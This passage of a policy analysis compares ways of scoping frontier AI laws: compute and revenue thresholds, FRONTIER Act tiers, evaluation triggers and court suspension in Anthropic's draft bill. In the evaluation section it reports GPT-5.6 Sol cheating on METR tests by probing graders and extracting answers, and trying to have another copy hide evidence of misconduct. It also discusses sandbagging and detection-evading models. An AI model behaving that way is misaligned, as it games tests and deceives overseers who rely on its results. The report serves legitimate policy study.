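According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic argues that its chosen thresholds focus the obligations on models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. The framework adds that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

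The financial test counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, because a company trying to burden start-ups would not propose to exempt them. Anthropic has also raised the revenue figure. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that an earlier proposal for transparency rules set it at around $100 million a year, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. A more plausible version of the charge concerns Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic already employs people to write safety policies and test models, so a law requiring that work might cost it less than a competitor that had done little of it. This would fit Salop and Scheffman's theory, but it would also be true of any company that had taken precautions early, whatever its motives.

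The competitive stakes depend on how much compliance costs. EconoTimes gives no estimate in its account of Sacks's argument, and neither does the conservative newsletter amuseonx, which also treats large compliance departments as a fixed cost that favours established firms. A useful estimate would need to price each duty separately, because publishing a report with each new model takes far less work than continuous outside assessment. It would also need to exclude testing and security work that a company would have done anyway.

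### How far behind the frontier a fixed threshold falls

A gap of 100 times sounds enormous, but the largest training runs have grown so quickly that it represents only a few years. If the largest run today uses F operations and the largest runs grow g-fold each year, then the largest run t years ago used F / g^t. A threshold at L operations marks the frontier of

t = log(F / L) / log g

years ago. With Sacks's figures, F is 10^27 and L is 10^25. If growth is fivefold a year, then

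t = log 100 / log 5 ≈ 2.9 years,

which leads back from late November 2026 to January 2024. At the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler estimated, the answer is 3.3 years, or the summer of 2023.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, provides a rough check. Working backwards from 10^27 FLOP at fourfold annual growth gives 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest run that month, which matches the estimate for Llama. Fivefold growth gives only 2.2 × 10^25. The largest run can't have been smaller than Llama's, so either growth has been slower than fivefold or today's largest runs exceed 10^27. Anthropic says that many of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26. If those models are the better comparison, the gap is under tenfold, and the threshold is less than a year and a half behind at fivefold growth.

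The calculation supports Sacks's word "eventually". A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP falls another year behind the largest training runs each year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would use 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP by late 2028, and a developer almost five years behind them in compute would still be above the threshold.

Whether covering newcomers is a fault depends on how capable a model a developer can train with 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, so covering a newcomer that trains an equally capable model would add little safety. But with efficiency gains since 2024, a newcomer would probably train a more capable model with the same compute.

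### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Legislators can reduce the conflict by combining compute with a measure of a company's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, does this with three tiers. All three require the developer to have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The upper two also require the developer and its affiliates to have together exceeded set totals for both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. The duties in the table come from Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

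| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
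| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. It also counts affiliates, so a developer can't avoid a tier by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Oddly, money spent on safety testing brings a company closer to the next tier, though this could matter only to a company already near the boundary.

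An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, set a minimum revenue even for ordinary "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act has no such minimum in its lowest tier, so a small company whose training run exceeds 10^26 operations must still publish a report on the model.

The bill's sponsors present the financial tests as protection for small firms. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and that tying coverage to research spending leaves smaller innovators free to build. An Under Secretary of Commerce must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them, but only Congress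 can lower them to cover smaller firms.

That restriction conflicts with another part of the same provision, which requires the Under Secretary to aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. Allowing officials only to raise the threshold reassures start-ups that no official will later extend the law to them, but it also prevents officials from correcting a threshold that has become too high.

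The fixed penalties are also harder on companies near the bottom of a tier. The maximum for most violations is $1 million per violation per day, so thirty days of a single violation could cost $30 million. That would be 60 percent of three years' revenue for a company that had just entered the middle tier, but 0.6 percent for one that had just entered the top tier. The smaller company would still have had $1 billion to spend on AI, so it would hardly be a typical start-up.

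The newsletter amuseonx compares a firm with $5 billion in revenue to a laboratory of twelve engineers and argues that only the first can afford to keep an outside assessor on hand. The comparison doesn't match the bill's requirements very well because, as the newsletter acknowledges, only the top tier needs a licensed assessor. Its concern about waiting times is better founded. If only a few organisations qualify as assessors, a company about to enter the top tier could wait months for an assessment that its established rivals had already arranged. The newsletter suggests that Congress decide whether a developer can take its evidence from one assessor to another and require assessors to publish their waiting times.

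### How combined tests sort companies

Two laws can use similar dollar amounts and still cover different companies. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, while Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two. California, New York and Illinois use revenue alone for their heavier duties. The table applies these tests to five invented companies. It assumes that yearly figures have held steady for three years, all revenue comes from AI, and all AI spending goes to research and development.

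| Invented company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Growing challenger | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $400 million | Lighter duties | Middle tier | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
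| Efficient seller | 5 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Industry leader | 10^27 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Heavier duties | Top tier | Covered |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no financial test would cover all five. Adding Anthropic's test would exempt the start-up and the growing challenger.

A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on AI but sells nothing is the hardest case for laws that rely on revenue. It might have one of the most capable models in the world, yet it would avoid the heavier state duties. Almost any commercial developer spending on this scale would meet the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue minimum, but a company that used its models only for internal research would not. Anthropic's proposal would cover the laboratory because it applies to developers that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold.

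The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 would matter for a large company like the efficient seller. It has ample money for compliance, but its training runs are too small for the state laws or the FRONTIER Act to cover it. Exempting such a wealthy company is hard to justify as protection for start-ups.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more thorough change in 2025. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, they argued that a frontier AI law should cover large developers as businesses, rather than particular models or uses. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, and their risky products also change quickly.

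Ball and Ramakrishnan argued, like other critics of compute thresholds, that training compute leaves out the software and computing power used to run a model, and that a fixed number can soon be out of date. They doubted that letting an agency update the number would solve the problem, since choosing new criteria is difficult too. They also rejected the main alternative, regulating uses of AI. Rules for hospitals or employers that use AI can discourage them from adopting it and so reduce developers' sales, even though such rules may appear to spare developers.

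The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models, a category that excludes models below 10^26 operations. A law that covered the company instead could require precautions for everything it builds, including a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. Regulators would not need to count operations for each model or decide whether a fine-tuned version was a new one.

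Lawmakers would still have to decide which companies count as large, so the proposal moves the argument over thresholds from models to companies. Spending is probably easier to audit than training compute, because companies already keep financial records. But a spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous biological model, or one that cheaply copied a larger developer's model through distillation. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accepted this limit, in that they did not offer company-based regulation as the only way to regulate AI. Their proposal also excluded specialised systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

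The FRONTIER Act partly matches their design. How much a developer must do depends on money, but compute still determines whether the law applies.

### Whom each design wins over

A low threshold based on compute alone gives start-ups and their investors a reason to resist, while a high one leaves the cost to the leading companies. If lawmakers add a minimum revenue or research budget, they can lower the compute threshold without losing the start-ups' consent. In the table, the growing challenger would prefer Anthropic's framework to the FRONTIER Act, while the efficient seller would prefer any law with a compute threshold starting at 10^26 operations. The laboratory with no product would probably oppose any law triggered by spending alone, including a company-based law that uses research budgets.

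These preferences are based on the assumption that companies care only about their own costs, and the public record provides limited evidence of anyone changing sides over scope. Franklin's support for the FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of the financial tests attracting a politician who worries about start-ups. Similarly, Sacks said in an October 2026 post that some of Anthropic's ideas could be acceptable for true frontier companies. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report relayed by amuseonx. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said that a federal framework should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. That position would be consistent with a leading developer either accepting the burden or expecting it to be heavier for its rivals.

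Changing the threshold cannot satisfy people who object to the duties themselves. Sacks complained in August that models would wait in a queue for government tests, an objection that would apply equally if the law covered only three companies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has the opposite objection to the FRONTIER Act. He considers outside audits insufficient and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, according to amuseonx. Ramakrishnan, who had argued for covering only large developers, called Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad".

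## Objections to rules that act on evaluation results

An evaluation trigger comes closer to measuring danger than a compute threshold does, but it requires much more human judgement. Someone has to design the test, decide how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, score the attempts and judge whether the result crosses the threshold. Companies and safety advocates both object to parts of this process, often for opposite reasons.

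A hypothetical law might forbid a company to release any model that can break into a business's computer network without human help. An evaluator would build a practice network, let the model attack it, and compare the model's success rate with a limit written in the law.

### What a test result means

A company whose model failed this test could reply that the practice network had no security staff watching it, so the model might not succeed against a real network. If the model passed, a sceptic could object that the evaluator's tools were faulty or the practice network unusually hard. Both objections concern validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers claim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and want to protect the criteria from developers who might tune a model to pass. They also warn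 that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one, so a limit on the success rate is of little use unless the law also sets the number of attempts. The law would have to specify which tools the model gets and whether the evaluator may turn off its safety restrictions. A company can fairly say that its customers will never use an unrestricted version, but someone who stole the model might, and so might a criminal who got around the restrictions.

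### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, had trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

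GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, which the table compares with a hypothetical legal limit of 40 hours, or one working week.

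| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Against a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

A model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the work, which supports METR's usual practice of scoring such attempts as failures. But finding a flaw in the test software also takes skill, and lawmakers concerned about hacking might want to count it. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, although exclusion may seem neutral.

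Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by writing METR's usual rule into the law. That would create an odd incentive, because training a model to cheat less might raise its score and push it over the limit. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a legal test would have to specify the wording too.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also judged that the model fell short of the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for AI self-improvement. This approach was sensible, but it replaced the number with expert judgement. A company stopped from releasing a model on that basis would have good reason to question the purpose of a numerical limit.

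### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, or it may hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score could therefore come from a harmless model or from one that is hiding what it can do.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct, and METR reasoned that the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot show whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, since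 that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

Any trigger that penalises misbehaviour in a test would give developers a reason to train the visible signs away, and that training might teach the model to hide the misbehaviour. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, and such a trigger could discourage that restraint.

### False alarms and missed dangers

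Even a good test misses some dangerous models and flags some safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 new models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would flag 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, 135 in all, and clear 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones.

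In general, if b is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged models that are dangerous = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)] = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30 percent

share of cleared models that are dangerous = (1 − s)b / [(1 − s)b + (1 − f)(1 − b)] = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 1.2 percent.

Companies fear false alarms. If the law blocks every flagged model, about 70 percent of the blocked models are safe, and their developers lose sales and time to competitors with no gain in safety. The public has more reason to fear the dangerous models that pass. One percent of cleared models are dangerous, well below the original 5 percent, but ten dangerous models still reach the market with a clean result. If each of them caused $1 billion in damage, the expected loss per cleared model would be nearly $12 million,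 and people outside the company would probably bear most of it.

A regulator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The next table adds a more lenient limit and a stricter one, again with invented figures.

| Limit | Dangerous models caught, of 50 | Safe models flagged, of 950 | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
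| Lenient | 25 | 19 | 57% | 2.6% |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Strict | 48 | 285 | 14% | 0.3% |

Moving from the middle limit to the strict one catches eight more dangerous models but also flags 190 more safe ones, about 24 false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught. If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, the stricter limit is worthwhile as long as a false alarm costs less than about $42 million. A company and a regulator could agree on every number in the table and still choose different limits, because the company pays for the false alarms.

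The balance also depends on the share of models that are dangerous. If 1 percent of all models were dangerous, only about 7 percent of those flagged by the same test would be dangerous. That figure would rise to 77 percent if 30 percent of all models were dangerous. The companies' complaint about false alarms therefore becomes weaker as dangerous models become more common.

Nobody knows the error rates of these evaluations. To measure them, evaluators would need a set of models whose danger was already certain, and there have been no catastrophes to learn from. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths.

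Lawmakers can reduce the harm from false alarms by requiring a closer test of flagged models before blocking them. If the 135 flagged models went through a second test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors, it would flag 32 dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, so about 77 percent of the twice-flagged models would be dangerous. But the second test would miss eight more dangerous models, bringing the total missed to 18. The calculation also fails if both tests make the same mistake, as they might with a model that recognises tests.

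### Secrecy, choice and payment

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential material, and that it did not change the conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An earlier METR report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes the same notice about approval.

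Companies worry that evaluators will learn too much. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed the yearly audits in Illinois's Senate Bill 315. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said in remarks carried by SoylentNews that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to trust those who had read the full report.

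Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. A company that also picks and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one, and the evaluator knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies. They also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

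California legislators dropped independent audits, due to begin in 2030, from Senate Bill 53 to meet opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). An Illinois bill kept its audit requirement. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, who called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. His objection was weak, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to pay for the audits, testified in favour of the bill.

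### The incentive not to test

If a bad result creates a duty and no law requires the test, a company can avoid the duty by not testing. In the example above, the test flags 13.5 percent of all models. If a flag caused a delay costing $200 million, testing a model would cost an expected $27 million plus the evaluator's fee. A company that tested carefully would also be at a disadvantage against a competitor that did not. Lawsuits give companies some reason to test anyway, since a developer that never looked for an obvious danger may appear negligent. But a written record of a bad result can also help plaintiffs.

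The usual reply is that the law can require the test itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy programme that every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model on request. They could not release the model without complying, and violators would face daily fines. Compute would determine whose models must be tested, so a company could not avoid testing by remaining unaware of what its model can do.

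A company required to test its own model can comply with a weak test, giving the model few attempts and poor tools, and then truthfully report a low score. This is a strong reason to use outside evaluators and to set minimum standards for their work.

Government testing also raises the problem of how long a company must wait for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework based on a compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's in-house AI testers. Under the framework, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's capacity to finish on time. Removing the deadline would solve that problem, but an understaffed agency could then hold up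 a safe model indefinitely, the delay David Sacks had in mind when he attacked a "DMV for AI".

### The Massachusetts dispute

Companies that accept outside assessment may still disagree about how much of it the law should require. On July 23, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that includes rules for AI (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). Ryan reports that leading AI developers would need an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, a first for an American state (*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). Reviewers would assess whether the models could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion or more in property damage. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to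 halt development.

OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic called "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side. OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois, whose yearly audit mainly checks whether a company obeys its own safety policy and makes the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts would require a similar yearly check, but it would also require more frequent reviews that assess a model's dangers independently of the developer's policy. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

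Fowler's comparison is as much about the depth of the reviews as their frequency. A deeper review is harder to pass with tidy paperwork alone, which is presumably why the Senate wanted one. Frequency matters because companies release models throughout the year. For a model released at a random point between reviews, the average wait for the next one is 60 days under a 120-day cycle and about six months under a yearly cycle.

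More reviews also mean more false alarms. At the illustrative rate of 10 percent per review, a safe model has a 27 percent chance of at least one false alarm in three reviews if the errors are independent. Because the state would publish the findings, a false alarm could damage a company's reputation even though it could not stop a release.

OpenAI itself raised different objections, warning that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the attacks lawmakers fear. It's not obvious why they would, since the reviews happen on set dates and the state could not use them to halt a model. A company might still hold a model back to avoid a bad public finding, or because the staff finishing the release are also needed to help the reviewers. OpenAI also argued that different rules in different states cause confusion without adding safety. That would be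 a good argument against a slightly different form or deadline, but an independent judgement of danger adds something substantive to a check of whether a company follows its own policy.

When Ryan reported on the proposal in August, it still needed the agreement of the state House and Governor Maura Healey. Healey was trying to attract AI companies and had not included the safeguards in her own version of the package.

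### The action trigger in Anthropic's draft bill

The Massachusetts reviews end with a published finding, while an assessment under Anthropic's draft federal bill could lead to a court order. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

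The harm threshold is high, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. CNA reports that the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

Mother Jones (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill a few people, and that the list of harms leaves out others such as AI-powered fraud. Mowshowitz pointed to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which fell below the threshold although he thought any reasonable person would want such an event reported. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic answered that the threshold came from California law and would not excuse companies from liability or limit the government's other tools, but he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the number. His defence works better for reporting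 than for blocking, because a reporting threshold like California's can be applied after the harm occurs, while a judge deciding whether to stop a model has to predict the harm.

That prediction is hard to prove from test results. In the worked example, a flagged model has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. If a judge required danger to be more likely than not, one such test could not justify an order, although a second independent test could raise the chance to 77 percent. If the judge accepted a smaller chance because the possible harm was so large, most of the suspended models would be safe.

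The draft also puts most of the burden of proof on the government. According to Hashim, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. The judge would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

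Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. According to CNA, Washington had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Cimino also said the standard must not be so high that officials never use the power, and he compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz thought the comparison counted against the draft, because under workplace safety law a judge can order a temporary halt without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model at once and the company to be able to challenge the order quickly in court. Mistaken halts would then be more frequent but shorter, and whether companies could tolerate them would depend on how fast the courts worked.

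Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, describes senators' talks in September about a related arrangement that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test models. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a release, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

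Critics also complained about the evaluators who would supply the evidence. The House's FRONTIER Act would license them, but under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves, and the companies they assessed could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Bullock still called the proposal "pretty reasonable" on X, and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

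Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would propose requirements for evaluators soon. The company also promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists third-party evaluation among the subjects on which the draft would override state rules, so the draft as written might have cancelled the Massachusetts reviews that Anthropic had praised that summer. Cimino said the revision would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

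He defended other parts of the draft as responses to the summer's security incidents. Under the draft, a court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it publicly, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz, who opposed the bill overall, considered the power over internal use a big improvement.

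The draft was weaker than what Anthropic's leaders had publicly advocated. In June, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, which must be certified before they carry passengers. The Decoder summarises his position as mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. The draft bill would instead let a company release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

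Amodei moved closer to the critics on November 30, 2026, when he published what he called "an early outline" of legislation, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, and that states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Officials would no longer have to show that a disaster was imminent, but they would have to set the capability limits and decide how to score the tests.

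## Why governments avoid triggers that bind them

The limits in Amodei's outline would bind officials as well as companies. If a law bans running any model that scores above a certain level, the agency in charge must act on the score or explain why it didn't. Governments have mostly declined to accept that constraint. They have been more willing to ask companies for information, or to hold broad powers that no measurement requires them to use.

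### What an agency gives up

If an automatic trigger requires an agency to suspend any model that passes a hacking test, the agency has to do so even when hospitals are already using the model to find flaws in their own software, or when the developer shows that the test network had a fault. An agency with discretion could take these facts into account.

Discretion also lets officials bargain. An official who may suspend a model can offer to hold off if the company adds a safeguard or hands over its test results. If suspension is mandatory, the official can't make that offer. But Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot give way is sometimes in the stronger position. For example, a company has little reason to lobby an agency that has no power to grant an exception.

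The third cost is exposure to blame. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. A simple model shows how this could affect an AI regulator. An official thinks a model is dangerous with probability p. Suspending a safe model brings blame A, from the company and its users. Leaving a dangerous one in use brings a larger blame B, but only if disaster strikes while the official is still in office, which has probability q. An official who only wants to minimise blame will suspend the model if

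pqB > (1 − p)A.

In the earlier example, 30 percent of flagged models were dangerous, so p is 30 percent. If q is 5 percent and B is 20 times A, the left side is 0.3A and the right side is 0.7A, so the official does nothing. If the official also counted disasters that happened after they left office, and this raised q to 50 percent, the left side would be 3A and suspension would be the obvious choice.

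A published trigger adds another kind of blame, L, for ignoring a line that everyone can see the model has crossed:

pqB + L > (1 − p)A.

The official in the example now acts if L is more than 0.4A. L makes inaction worse for the official, which is the reason to want a trigger and also the reason an agency would rather not have one. Without a trigger, the agency can do nothing and leave no record of having decided to.

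A trigger can also protect officials. An official who suspends a model because the statute requires it can blame the statute. Weaver traced part of the appeal of pensions that rise automatically with inflation to this kind of protection. The protection works only if people trust the measurement, though, and an agency with few technical staff would struggle to defend a disputed AI test against a company that knows the model far better.

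Discretion also has a more respectable defence. Louis Kaplow's "Rules Versus Standards" (1992) compares the effort of settling a law's content in advance with the effort of settling it case by case. A precise rule is worth writing if the same situation keeps coming up, but rare and varied cases often take less effort to decide afterwards. Only a handful of companies release frontier models, and each model differs from the last, so Kaplow's argument favours discretion here. But companies need to know what the law requires before they spend money on a training run, and officials can use discretion to favour one company over another or to put off a decision they know they should make.

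### Bank supervisors and capital ratios

In the 1980s, American bank regulators put off closing insolvent savings and loan associations in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which created a system called prompt corrective action. It ties supervisory action to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to.

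Supervisors sort banks into five categories using several ratios, two of which appear in the table. The first counts risky loans more heavily than safe assets, and the second treats all assets alike. A bank that falls short on either ratio drops to the lower category.

| Category | Capital relative to risk-weighted assets | Capital relative to total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | None |
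| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisor must also impose at least one listed measure, such as a forced sale of shares or new management |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Supervisor must close the bank or take control of it within 90 days, unless an exception applies |

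A bank with $1 billion in assets and $45 million in capital has a ratio of 4.5 percent on the second measure and counts as adequately capitalised. If it loses $10 million on bad loans, the ratio falls to about 3.5 percent and the bank is undercapitalised. Another $16 million in losses would leave it with $19 million against $974 million in assets, a ratio of just under 2 percent, which would start the 90 days.

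The 90-day rule leaves the supervisor some discretion. The supervisor can choose another course if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees. Both agencies must renew this decision every 90 days. After roughly a year, the supervisor must close the bank unless it is solvent and recovering and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

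The 2008 financial crisis tested prompt corrective action. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that more than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed had caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were comparable to those of failed banks that had not gone through it.

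The GAO blamed the use of capital as the measure, because capital falls only after trouble has appeared in a bank's loans, earnings or management. By the time the capital ratio falls below the threshold, it may be too late to save the bank. But supervisors who had discretion to act earlier had not used it consistently. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, on average for over a year before they failed. The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on earlier warning signs.

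Comparing losses among failed banks probably understates the triggers' effect, because it leaves out banks that raised money to stay above a threshold and survived. Regulators told the GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

For AI, the closest parallel to a low capital ratio is a harm threshold that applies only once disaster is imminent, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill. Training compute has the opposite weakness, since a developer can measure it before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. An AI regulator would also lack a long record of failures like the one that let the GAO work out which warning signs had predicted trouble at banks.

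### Land and wildlife agencies

Banking agencies accepted triggers because Congress imposed them, but agencies that manage forests, rivers and wildlife often write their own plans. Many of these agencies practise adaptive management, in which they take an action, monitor the results and adjust. In "Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management" (2012), Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz define a trigger in such plans as a commitment, negotiated beforehand, that specifies what action an agency will take, and when, based on monitoring results. For example, a forest plan might require the agency to halt logging in a district if fewer than 40 pairs of owls nested there.

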